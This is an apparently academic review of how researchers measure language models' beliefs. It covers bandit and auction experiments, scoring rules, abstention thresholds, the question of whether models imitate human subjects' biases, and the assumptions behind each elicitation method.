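*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model acts on a calculation it has just made. The model, Gemma2 27B, made 50 button presses in a row, choosing among several buttons each time. Each button gave random rewards around an average hidden from the model. The model's instructions were to score every button by a standard formula and then act on the scores. The formula adds a bonus to the button's average reward so far, and the bonus shrinks as the model presses that button more often. A button that has averaged 1.13 over three presses scores 1.13 + √(1/3), or about 1.71. An untried button scores infinity, so a model that follows the formula tries every button before it repeats any.

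The model's calculations pointed to the right button in 87 percent of steps. Even then, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58 percent) instead of the one with the highest score (21 percent). The paper's introduction gives 64 percent instead of 58, and it isn't clear whether the 58 and 21 percent are shares of all steps or only of those with a correct calculation. Either way, the model acted on a correct calculation no more than about a quarter of the time.

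The best button tried so far can differ from the best button overall only while some button is untried, so most of the failures were failures to try a new button. When Schmied and colleagues had the model press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the formula. The failures seem to come more from a strong tendency to repeat what has worked than from a general inability to act on a calculation.

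Other small models have the same problem. *PaperGuide* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on a version with three buttons. In steps where the model's reasoning had identified the right button, it pressed that button 41.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from pressing at random. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.5 with reasoning always chose correctly when Sun and colleagues gave it the probability it needed.

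### Bids that follow the plan

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is the best strategy whatever the others do. The auction works much like the matching mechanism. In both, your number determines only which outcome you get, and a number you don't control determines the price or the odds.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had models bid against two rivals for items worth between $0 and $49. They chose four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because these still make mistakes. All four bid too low on average, by $0.50 to $5.30. Before each bid, the model wrote a short plan. When the plan named an amount, the actual bid almost always matched it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 and an average difference of 28 to 82 cents. The mistakes were therefore already in the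 plans. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned this about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to repeat a number it had written a few words earlier. Stated and actual bids would be correlated anyway, because both rise with the item's value.

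To improve the bids, Zhu and colleagues then gave the models a short note explaining that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay. The note reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans written after reading it repeated its point. Asking the models to think about the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2 to 43 percent but hardly changed the bids. Researchers therefore can't judge whether a model has understood an incentive by how well it explains the incentive.

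Newer models made almost no errors under the usual description of the auction. GPT-5 bid exactly the item's value whenever its plan included a formal proof that this was best. Claude Sonnet 5 also bid truthfully under the usual description, but its average error rose to $8.70 when the prompt described the same auction in terms of a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid. The error rose because, in many plans, the model mistook the auction for one in which winners pay their own bids. It correctly derived the best strategy for that auction, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of the item's value. Its truthful bids under the usual description may therefore have depended on recognizing the auction.

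### Passing over the best option

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, removed the difficulty of understanding the rule. They told six open models what an item was worth, listed five or seven possible bids with the chance that each would win, and gave the formula for expected profit. Suppose the item is worth $100:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
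|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60% | $30.00 |
| $70 | 80% | $24.00 |
| $90 | 95% | $9.50 |

A model might write out all three profits correctly and then answer $90. Khaleti and colleagues found many such cases. For DeepSeek-8B and three Qwen models, 40 to 48 percent of the wrong answers were the highest bid on the list, compared with the 18 percent or so expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The highest bid is the most likely to win but leaves the least profit.

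Some of these failures came from how the experimenters asked for answers. In the main runs, they stopped the reasoning after 768 tokens and demanded an answer. The models then achieved 42 to 85 percent of the improvement that a calculator would have made over their answers without reasoning. When five of the models could finish reasoning, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens, they achieved 91 to 100 percent. The experimenters had also placed the demand for an answer before the marker that ends a model's reasoning. Moving it after the marker raised the weakest model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, from about 42 to 84 percent.

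Granite-3.2-8B kept passing over the best option after both changes, and doing so still caused more than half of its losses. It usually finished reasoning before the limit. Khaleti and colleagues did not test the largest models.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether models act on their reasoning because they measured different steps. Zhu and colleagues compared a stated decision with the action that followed, while Khaleti and colleagues compared the value of each option with the decision. In both studies, a model that had stated a decision usually carried it out. The main exception was Phi-4-mini-reasoning, whose answer matched the choice stated in its reasoning only 57 percent of the time when the demand for an answer came before the marker, but 95 percent when it came after. Granite's final answer matched its stated choice in 93 percent of finished cases. Its mistake was stating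 the wrong choice after calculating the right values.

For belief reports, this suggests checking the written reasoning for two errors. A model might misunderstand the scoring rule and report the wrong number that its reasoning led to. Or it might calculate that 0.7 earns the best score and then report 0.6. Khaleti and colleagues caught 53 to 88 percent of the wrong bids with a program that compared each answer with the values in the reasoning. The same check would work for scores, but only if the model writes them out.

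### What the model's activations show

Written reasoning may leave out information that a model has. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the study in which a model moved toward a wall it had correctly reported, also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Before it began to reason, the probes identified with 100 percent accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations absent from their training data. They usually identified the model's position to within one square.

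The researchers also inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each situation, then calculated how much value it lost by not making the best move given the probe readings. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, although the probes read the model's position less accurately by then. Reasoning seems to have made the moves fit the available information better without making that information more precise.

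The accuracy of these numbers depends on the inferred values, which predicted 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent after. With four possible moves, random guessing would predict 25 percent. Much of the loss measured before reasoning may therefore reflect poor estimates of what the model valued.

The experiments that changed the reasoning are more convincing. When the researchers replaced part of the model's reasoning with text from a different situation, the model gave the move that matched the new text a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Pushing its activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Similarly, a probe might read a credence of 0.7 from a model whose reports depend on something else.

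The written reasoning is also an incomplete record. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, often hundreds of tokens before a choice appeared in the text. A plan that matches the action may therefore describe a decision the model has already made.

### A stated threshold and the model's own confidence

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) came closest to testing whether models respond to a scoring rule in a prompt. A correct answer to a factual question earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and declining to answer *t* points, so a model should answer only if its credence in its answer is above *t*. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models and several larger ones.

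The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the incentive on how often the models declined to answer. With *t* at 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models declined slightly less often when the reward for declining was higher. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found a similar insensitivity to incentives, with models declining some questions even when a wrong answer carried no penalty and a guess could only raise their score.

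Moon also gave models prompts that stated the chance that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04, while two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two judged their own answers, raising the threshold *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share they declined by only about three percentage points. They could partly apply the threshold to a probability in the prompt but hardly seemed to apply it to their own confidence.

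A more charitable explanation is possible, because the change in *t* matters only for answers in which the model's credence is between 0.5 and 0.9. If its credence in every answer were outside that range, it would be right to decline the same questions at both thresholds. A better test would use a rule that calls for a different response at almost every credence.

### A rule that rewards exaggeration

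The improper linear rule, which pays *r* if the event occurs and 1 − *r* if it does not, is such a rule. Suppose these are chances of winning a fixed prize and the model's credence is 0.7. Its overall chance of winning is

0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.4*r*,

which is highest at *r* = 1. Each possible answer suggests a different explanation:

| Number chosen | Chance of winning | Likely explanation |
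|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | The model is trying to win the prize |
| 0.7 | 58% | It reports its credence whatever the rule, or mistakes the rule for a proper one |
| 0.5 | 50% | It wants the same chance whether or not the event occurs, or it is giving a default answer |
| 0 | 30% | It has read the rule backward |

If the average report is about 0.85, the researcher should look at the individual runs, since the model may be reporting 1 in half of them and 0.7 in the rest. Noise in the model's credence can't explain the reports of 0.7, because 1 is the best report for any credence above one half.

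The payment should be a chance at a single prize rather than a sum of money. If the payment were money, a chooser with square-root utility would do best by choosing about 0.84. One with logarithmic utility would choose exactly 0.7, because it would maximize 0.7 ln *r* + 0.3 ln(1 − *r*), which is the expected score under the logarithmic rule. That answer would be the best response to the incentive, even though it would look like indifference to it.

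The linear rule is also a standard textbook example, so a model may remember that the answer is 0 or 1. A less familiar rule can be made from the quadratic one by dividing the deduction by four when the event occurs. The best choice is then

*r* = *p* / [*p* + 4(1 − *p*)],

or about 0.37 for a credence of 0.7. A model that takes this for the ordinary quadratic rule would choose 0.7.

| Rule | Chance if the event occurs | Chance if it does not | Best choice | Overall chance | Overall chance from choosing 0.7 |
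|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − *r*)² | 1 − *r*² | 0.70 | 79% | 79% |
| Linear | *r* | 1 − *r* | 1 | 70% | 58% |
| Altered quadratic | 1 − (1 − *r*)²/4 | 1 − *r*² | 0.37 | 89% | 84% |

Nobody appears to have published this test on a language model. A researcher could run it as follows, with each question in a fresh context.

1. State that an event has a 70 percent chance, and ask which number gives the best chance of winning under each rule. This tests whether the model can derive the best report.
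2. Describe an urn with 70 red balls out of 100, and have the model choose a number that will determine its own chance of winning if the computer draws a red ball.
3. Repeat this for events whose chances the prompt doesn't give, such as whether a certain town has more than 50,000 people. Ask for a plain probability in other contexts to get a baseline.
4. Ask about the opposite of each event. Under the linear rule, the best choice should change from 1 to 0.
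5. Let the model finish reasoning before it answers, and compare any chances of winning it writes down with its choice.

A model that passes the first step but chooses 0.7 for the urn under the linear rule can work out the best report but doesn't give it. If it chooses correctly for the urn but not for the town, it has trouble applying the rule to its own credence. If it chooses correctly under the linear rule but chooses 0.7 under the altered quadratic rule, it is probably relying on rules it recognizes.

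The test should ask the model to choose a number, without calling it a probability or a forecast. Yamin and colleagues announced the squared-error score in a prompt that also asked for the model's "best probability estimate" and gave 0.50 for both outcomes in its sample answer. A researcher who put the linear rule into that prompt would be asking for honesty while rewarding exaggeration, and the sample answer might pull the model toward one half. A second version of the test can ask for the model's probability under the same linear rule. If the model chooses 1 in the neutral version and reports 0.7 in the second, it understands the incentive but still answers honestly.

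## When a model answers like a human subject

A model that reports 0.46 for an event with a probability of 0.63 may have misjudged the evidence. But its training text included accounts of experiments in which people made the same mistake, so it may instead have predicted what a human subject would say. In that case, the number would not measure the model's own credence. The same uncertainty applies to any result that resembles human behavior.

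### Four human habits and one urn

Take the earlier urn problem, in which the red urn starts with a chance of 3 in 10 and one red draw raises it to 0.63. Four common human habits would change the report in different ways:

| Habit | Report |
|---|---|
| Answering "fifty-fifty" when unsure | 0.50 |
| Rounding to the nearest ten percent | 0.60 |
| Moving the answer toward the center, with the students' estimated weight of 0.29 on one half | 0.59 |
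| Giving the draw half its proper weight | 0.46 |

The last row is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of the red urn start at 3/7, and a red draw should multiply them by 4, because the red urn holds four times as many red balls as the blue one. Someone who under-reacts by half multiplies them by √4 = 2 instead, which gives odds of 6/7, or a probability of 0.46.

Psychologists call this under-reaction "conservatism." *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) identifies a group of human subjects whose reports rise less steeply than Bayes' rule requires. Their reports are too low when the correct answer is above one half and too high when it is below, so conservatism can look just like a pull toward the center. A problem with unequal starting chances can distinguish the two. If the red urn starts with a 9 in 10 chance and the draw is blue, the correct answer is 0.69. A subject who under-reacts by half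 stays closer to 0.9 and reports 0.82, while one who is pulled toward the center reports 0.64.

People also overreact, especially to salient or recent information, as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which errors count as humanlike, because otherwise almost any error will qualify. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) sensibly classifies an answer as humanlike only if it is irrational and matches the most common human response, and it puts other irrational answers in a separate category.

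Models don't always make the human error of pulling probabilities toward the center. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) replicated a belief-updating study and found that 75 percent of GPT-4o's final probabilities and 89 percent of Claude's were at least 0.95. Both models nearly always treated the evidence as impossible under the alternative hypothesis, and in that case Bayes' rule requires certainty.

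### What models know about people's answers

The imitation reading requires models to be able to predict how subjects behave, and there is good evidence that they can. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The two were strongly correlated, and the predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85.

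The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff. The model couldn't have memorized those results, so it must have learned something more general about how people respond. This makes imitation harder to rule out, because a model could imitate subjects in an experiment it has never seen.

According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and coauthors repeated 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4, which reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of effects.

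Belief reports seem especially hard to predict. In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, a household's history and asked them to predict its next survey answers. Most models predicted spending, income and employment better than a rule that repeats the household's last answer, but none beat that rule on stated probabilities, such as the chance of losing a job. In the main probability tasks, 27 percent of people's answers were identical to their previous ones, and the models predicted such repeats too rarely.

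### Copying the differences without the concept

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) show how a model can reproduce human answers without a coherent belief behind them. They told GPT-3.5 to pretend to be each respondent to a Bank of England survey from February 2023, and gave it that person's age, income, class, housing and region, along with recent price rises for food, energy and other goods. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in inflation.

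The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each group's forecast of year-ahead inflation was, after accounting for the other characteristics.

| Groups compared | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Income above £45,000, compared with the lowest incomes | −1.18 | −0.85 |
| Upper middle class, compared with working class | −0.99 | −1.18 |
| Aged 45 to 54, compared with 16 to 24 | +2.09 | −0.05 |

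The model came close on income and class but missed the effect of age. It also failed to match individuals. The correlation between a respondent's answer and her simulated counterpart's never exceeded 0.07.

Anesti and colleagues then varied the price information. When food and restaurant prices rose one percentage point faster, GPT-3.5's estimate of current inflation rose by 0.68 points, though these items make up only 17 percent of the index. People also overreact to food prices, but a regression on past surveys estimates their response at about 0.3 points. Adding up the model's responses to all the components implies that its estimate would rise by 1.6 points if every price rose one point faster, whereas actual inflation would rise by one point.

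The study used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the prompt asked for an impersonation. It shows that a model can produce plausible survey answers without a consistent idea of inflation, but not that models impersonate people without being asked.

### Where the likeness breaks down

If models imitate whole populations of subjects, their answers should vary as much as people's do. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had GPT-4o and two Claude models play sellers who set a minimum price in 60 auctions. Each model played 40 sellers who had the demographic profiles of real subjects. The standard deviation of people's prices was 23, compared with 8 to 12 for the models.

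Feng and colleagues then showed the models a real subject's first 30 rounds and told them to continue in the same way. The gap between the models' prices and the subject's fell from 0.62 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The models' prices still varied less than people's. When the prompt instead told the models to maximize profit and use the record only for reference, the gap was about 0.40, so the human example influenced them even when they weren't told to copy it.

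Models' survey answers show the same lack of variety. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. This is evidence against models reproducing a whole population, but a model could still give the typical subject's answer every time.

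Models can also match people's average choices for different reasons. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models that learned from experience chose much as people did overall, but they did so by relying heavily on the most recent outcomes.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios described by an average return and a standard deviation, without assigning them personas or letting them reason first. All twelve were risk averse, as people usually are, but to very different degrees. The fitted preferences imply that Ministral-3-8B would choose a portfolio that returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 10 over one that returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30, while Qwen3-8B would choose the riskier one.

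The models' rankings were mostly orderly, and they consistently favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But when both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models strongly favored one label, which is hard to explain as copying human investors. Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Their risk aversion could reflect either imitation or a stable preference, since a model could have absorbed it from financial advice and still apply it consistently.

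### Five tests

A researcher who finds a humanlike bias in a model's reports can try to separate imitation from credence in five ways.

| Test | Expected from imitation | Expected from a biased credence |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the experiment | The bias shrinks | The bias remains |
| Change what the prompt says about other subjects | The report follows them | The report stays put |
| Ask for the model's answer and a typical subject's answer | The two match closely | The two can differ |
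| Compare a base model with its chat version | The bias is strongest in the base model | The bias survives assistant training |
| Offer bets on the same event in another setting | The bets fit the correct probability | The bets fit the biased report |

None of these is decisive alone. For example, a model that imitates people in general may keep the bias when the experiment is disguised, and assistant training can remove the bias either by correcting a real mistake or by stopping an imitation.

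### Disguising the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran the first test on classic psychology experiments. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented the same task as routine work. Some used the textbook version, and others used invented material with the same structure. The table shows gpt-oss-120B's results as percentages.

| Bias | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
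|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 |
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 49 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 101 |

Conformity is the share of trials in which the model repeated everyone else's wrong answer about the length of a line. Framing is the extra preference for a safe option when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains instead of losses. Sunk cost is the extra willingness to continue a failing project because of money already spent. Anchoring measures how far an estimate follows an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand, where 100 means it follows the number completely.

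Conformity appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The model sometimes wrote down the correct length and then said it was following the group, so it had not misjudged the line. This looks like imitation, but the name might also have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests using the wrong name to tell these explanations apart, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study. Two Llama models hardly conformed in any of these versions.

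The framing results show why unfamiliar content isn't enough to disguise an experiment. The effect was larger on the invented story than on the textbook one, so the model wasn't just repeating a memorized result. It may have learned what framing experiments generally find and applied that. However, the comparison used only one story of each kind.

Anchoring is the closest of the four to a belief report, and it didn't depend on the name. The anchor had no effect on the model's answer when the model could already answer correctly, but almost completely determined the answer when the quantity was invented. Following the anchor may have been reasonable in the second case, since it was the only information available. People typically rely partly on the anchor even when they know something about the answer.

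No published study seems to have applied this test to the pull toward the center. A researcher could replace the two urns with two suppliers of machine parts, keep the probabilities the same, and ask the model how likely it is that a particular supplier sent a batch, given the inspection of one part. Half of the prompts would mention a belief-elicitation experiment. If the model reports 0.59 for the urn and 0.63 for the supplier, its error depends on the setting, not the arithmetic.

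### Changing what people are said to do

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, ran the second test on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. It is measured as the ratio of the two weights, so 1 means equal weight. When GPT-4o read a research abstract reporting an average ratio of 1.96 in people, its choices implied a ratio of 1.79. After an abstract reporting 1.07, they implied 1.04. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 1.17 and 1.05. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which strongly encouraged copying.

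A second experiment left out that instruction. The models read about an invented study in which most people either avoided or accepted gambles with equal gains and losses. Qwen's ratio was 1.74 when most people avoided the gambles and about 0.93 when most accepted them. GPT-4o's ratio moved in the same direction, but by less. The results hardly changed when the invented study had 43 participants instead of 10,583. A model that treated other people's choices as evidence should have given more weight to the larger sample.

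These experiments concern preferences, which have no correct answer. Induced beliefs would give a stricter test. The researcher could tell the model in some runs that earlier participants gave the red urn 45 percent on average, and in other runs that they gave it 80 percent. Those answers add no information about the urn, so a model that relies on its own calculation should report 63 percent in both cases. The problem should be one the model reliably solves alone, because otherwise the model may reasonably take the others' answers as a hint.

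*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models did not consistently match people's answers to moral scenarios once the scenarios were reworded. A match on the original wording may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would answer a new version.

### The model's view and the typical subject's

In the third test, the researcher asks the model for the probability of the red urn in one fresh context and for the average answer of 100 students in another. If the model answers 0.63 and 0.55, it predicts the human error but doesn't make it. If both answers are 0.55, the model may be imitating the students, or it may be using its own estimate to predict theirs.

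An experiment that Bose set aside as a failure suggests that models can distinguish their own answers from people's. The model stated a preference and estimated how many others shared it. Its answers were far more consistent across repeated runs than people's would be, but it still predicted that only a modest majority would share its preference. Bose scored these estimates against the model's own repeated answers, which made them look 4 to 19 points too low, but they may have been reasonable forecasts of people.

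### Before and after assistant training

If a prompt reads like the transcript of an experiment, a base model, which has had no assistant training, will continue it with what a subject would say. If the base model makes a human error that the chat version of the same model does not, the error was probably part of the imitation.

Past findings fit this explanation but don't prove it. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) recounts that researchers found humanlike biases in GPT-3, but that later studies of newer models did not. The newer models also differed from GPT-3 in size and training data, so comparing the successive training stages of OLMo-2 would be a cleaner test.

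Base models can also resemble human subjects for reasons other than imitating people. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every pre-trained model it tested under-reacted to evidence, though larger ones followed Bayes' rule more consistently. The under-reaction was stronger when the evidence was an unlikely piece of text, so it may come from how the study measured beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size early in a repeated game but became too small later. A model copying a human subject who under-reacts would probably have made updates that were too small from the start.

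### When a borrowed bias becomes the model's own

Even if these tests show that a model learned its bias from people, the bias may still be the model's own. People also pick up habits of judgment from others, and a student who learned to say "fifty-fifty" from her parents may really believe the chances are even.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices then closely matched each target. That risk aversion came entirely from training, but someone who wants to predict the model's investments should treat it as the model's preference.

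The fifth test matters most here. Suppose a model reports 0.46 for the red urn. In a fresh context, the researcher offers it a choice between a bet that pays a prize if the part came from the matching supplier and a lottery with a 55 percent chance of the same prize. A model with a credence of 0.46 should take the lottery, and one with a credence of 0.63 should take the bet. If the model takes the lottery here, but takes the bet when the lottery's chance is only 40 percent, it is acting on the biased number. If it keeps taking the bet over the 55 percent lottery, it gave a human subject's answer to the urn question while acting on a better estimate.

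A model that imitates people thoroughly might also place the bets a biased person would place, so researchers should test whether it still imitates them when doing so lowers its payoff. Yechiam and Tarabeih told models that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value. The models chose the popular currency in 37.5 percent of runs when doing so did not reduce the average payoff, and in 17 percent when it halved the average payoff. Some of the copying stopped when the stated stakes rose, as one would expect of a habit the model can drop.

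Another test is to change the character the model plays. One sentence describing gpt-oss-120B as skeptical and independent-minded reversed Bose's framing effect on the named textbook task, from 62 to −32 points. Part of the change may come from the model simply following that description. Even so, a bias that changes with the description of the speaker is unlikely to be the model's own belief. The urn allows a stricter test, because a skeptic and a conformist who see the same red ball should both arrive at 0.63.

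## What each method presupposes, and whether language models qualify

If a model prefers a bet on rain to a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the same prize, a researcher may conclude that its credence in rain is above 0.6. That conclusion assumes, among other things, that the model would rather win than lose and that winning is worth as much to it on a wet day as on a dry one. The table shows which methods need which assumptions. "Yes" means the method can give the wrong credence if the assumption is false.

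| Assumption about the subject | Quadratic rule | Binarized rule | Matching and price lists | Exchangeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the larger prize, or the better chance of a prize | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Values money in proportion to the amount | Yes | No | No | No |
| Values the prize equally whether or not the event occurs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combines a lottery over lotteries into one overall chance | No | Yes | No | No |
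| Has no ambiguity attitude | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it feels the same about both bets |
| Judges each choice as if it were the only one | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Believes the payment will be made | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understands the rule | Yes, or trusts advice to be honest | Yes, or trusts advice to be honest | One row at a time | One choice at a time |
| Stays the same subject until the payoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

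Eliciting beliefs with a histogram requires the same assumptions as the rule used to score it. Asking a plain question requires none of these assumptions, but it relies on the subject to answer honestly without a reward.

### Choosing a prize and working for it

People in experiments almost always prefer more money to less, so economists rarely test the first assumption. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested a similar assumption on seven models. The models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted about 94 percent of the rest.

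The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a specified outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

| Difference between the two prompts | Judges preferred the entry from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
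| Appeal to make a strong effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when asked to, but not when better writing would bring about an outcome they preferred. Payment sometimes makes people think harder about their credences, but this result gives reason to doubt that a stated prize would do the same for a model. The result matters less for price lists, which need only choices, and the models' choices were orderly. The outcomes may also have been a poor test of motivation, since a model can rank lives in one country above lives in another and still try equally hard to save both.

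A researcher can check the first assumption more directly by including rows where one option is plainly better, such as a choice between a 40 percent and a 60 percent chance of the same prize. Healy also lists the condition that the size of the prize should not affect the matching probability. If a model switches at 60 percent for $8 and at 45 percent for $800, its switch point does not measure its credence alone.

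### When the prize is worth less if the event occurs

A model trained to avoid harm may value a prize less if winning it means that a patient has died. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of the prize depends on which state of the world occurs.

Write *v* for the value of the prize if the patient dies and *w* for its value if the patient lives. The bet on death is worth *pv*. A lottery with chance *q* can pay in either case, so it is worth *q*[*pv* + (1 − *p*)*w*]. The model is indifferent when

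*q* = *pv* / [*pv* + (1 − *p*)*w*].

If the prize is worth half as much after a death, the switch point is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, so the researcher would infer that credence instead of 0.30. The binarized rule gives the same wrong answer, because the report that maximizes the model's expected utility is also 0.18. The exchangeability method compares values of *pv* too, so it would put the splits in the wrong places.

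Asking about the opposite event does not expose the error. The switch point for survival would be 0.70/0.85, or 0.82, so the two switch points sum to 1. A model with a credence of 0.18 and no feelings about the patient would make exactly the same choices. A simple distaste for betting on a death, by contrast, would lower the first switch point without raising the second, so the two would sum to less than 1.

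People have such stakes too, like the subjects who enjoyed betting on their own success. Tsakas (2022) notes in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that ordinary choices can't identify beliefs unless the observer assumes the subject has no such stake. His solution uses a proxy, a second fact in which the subject has no stake once the original event is settled. The experimenter asks how likely the proxy is if the event occurs and if it does not.

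Arrival by ambulance could serve as a proxy. The researcher offers the model a choice between a bet that pays if the patient came by ambulance and dies, and a lottery that also pays only if the patient dies. Both prizes now have the value *v*, so *v* cancels out. Suppose the model's answers imply a 60 percent chance of an ambulance among patients who die and 20 percent among those who live, and the model has been told that 30 percent of such patients come by ambulance. Its credence in death must then satisfy 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.3, which gives *p* = 0.25.

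No published study seems to have measured state-dependent utility in a model. Zhou and Ackerman's results with harmful causes suggest, however, that morally charged consequences can change what a model produces. A researcher could first test for state-dependent utility by describing the same data as patients in some prompts and as machine parts in others. If the model reports the same probabilities under both descriptions but its switch points differ, the prize is probably worth different amounts to it in different states.

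### Payoffs that a prompt assigns

Experimenters hope that real money will outweigh whatever else their subjects care about. With language models, researchers usually write the payoffs into the prompt and assume that the model adopts them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues tested this assumption by stating penalties for errors and deferrals in the prompt, then inferring the penalties the models had applied.

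The stated penalties usually moved the models in the right direction. Some models moved only partway to the target, some overshot it, and in a minority of cases models moved the wrong way, including 12.5 percent of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target, and DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way. Where a model moved only partway, its decisions still partly reflected the penalties it had applied before, though these results don't show that models revert to their own preferences.

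If a model only partly adopts the penalties stated in a prompt, the belief inferred from its choices can be badly distorted. Suppose a model by default treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, and its credence that a patient is ill is 0.5. The researcher varies the stated penalties to find where the model switches diagnosis. A model that fully adopted them would switch when the two penalties were equal, which correctly implies a credence of 0.5. If the model moves only halfway from its own ratio to the stated one on a logarithmic scale, it switches when the prompt makes a false alarm four times as bad as a missed case, and the researcher would infer a credence of 0.8.

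Stating the penalties can also change the reported belief. As with the squared-error score, the effect was largest for Llama 4 Scout, whose probabilities typically moved by 0.22. For GPT-5, the shift was close to the ordinary variation.

Lotteries for a single prize avoid some of this trouble because the model has no penalties to weigh against each other. With other methods, the researcher can measure the distortion by asking about patients whose chances are given in the prompt, then correct for it, as Offerman and colleagues did with dice.

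### Lotteries over lotteries, and unknown odds

Healy describes the experimental evidence on whether people combine lotteries correctly as mostly negative, though somewhat better for scoring rules. He also proves that the binarized quadratic rule and all its rescaled versions are incentive compatible only for subjects who do combine them correctly. A model that reasons can easily multiply the chances, but we lack direct evidence that models choose according to the result.

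Price lists avoid that assumption but require the subject to judge each row separately. People in Brown and Healy's experiment apparently failed to do this when they saw all the rows together. Healy is less worried that people will combine rows to escape ambiguity, and in a direct test only about 2 percent of subjects seemed to. Presenting each row to a model in a separate context removes both problems.

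Ambiguity attitudes vary widely among people, and a single model's attitude can shift. In *Sparks of Rationality*, one technique for steering models toward sadness made two of them less averse to the unknown urn. Such shifts make the attitude hard to correct for, because the researcher has to measure it under the same conditions as the belief.

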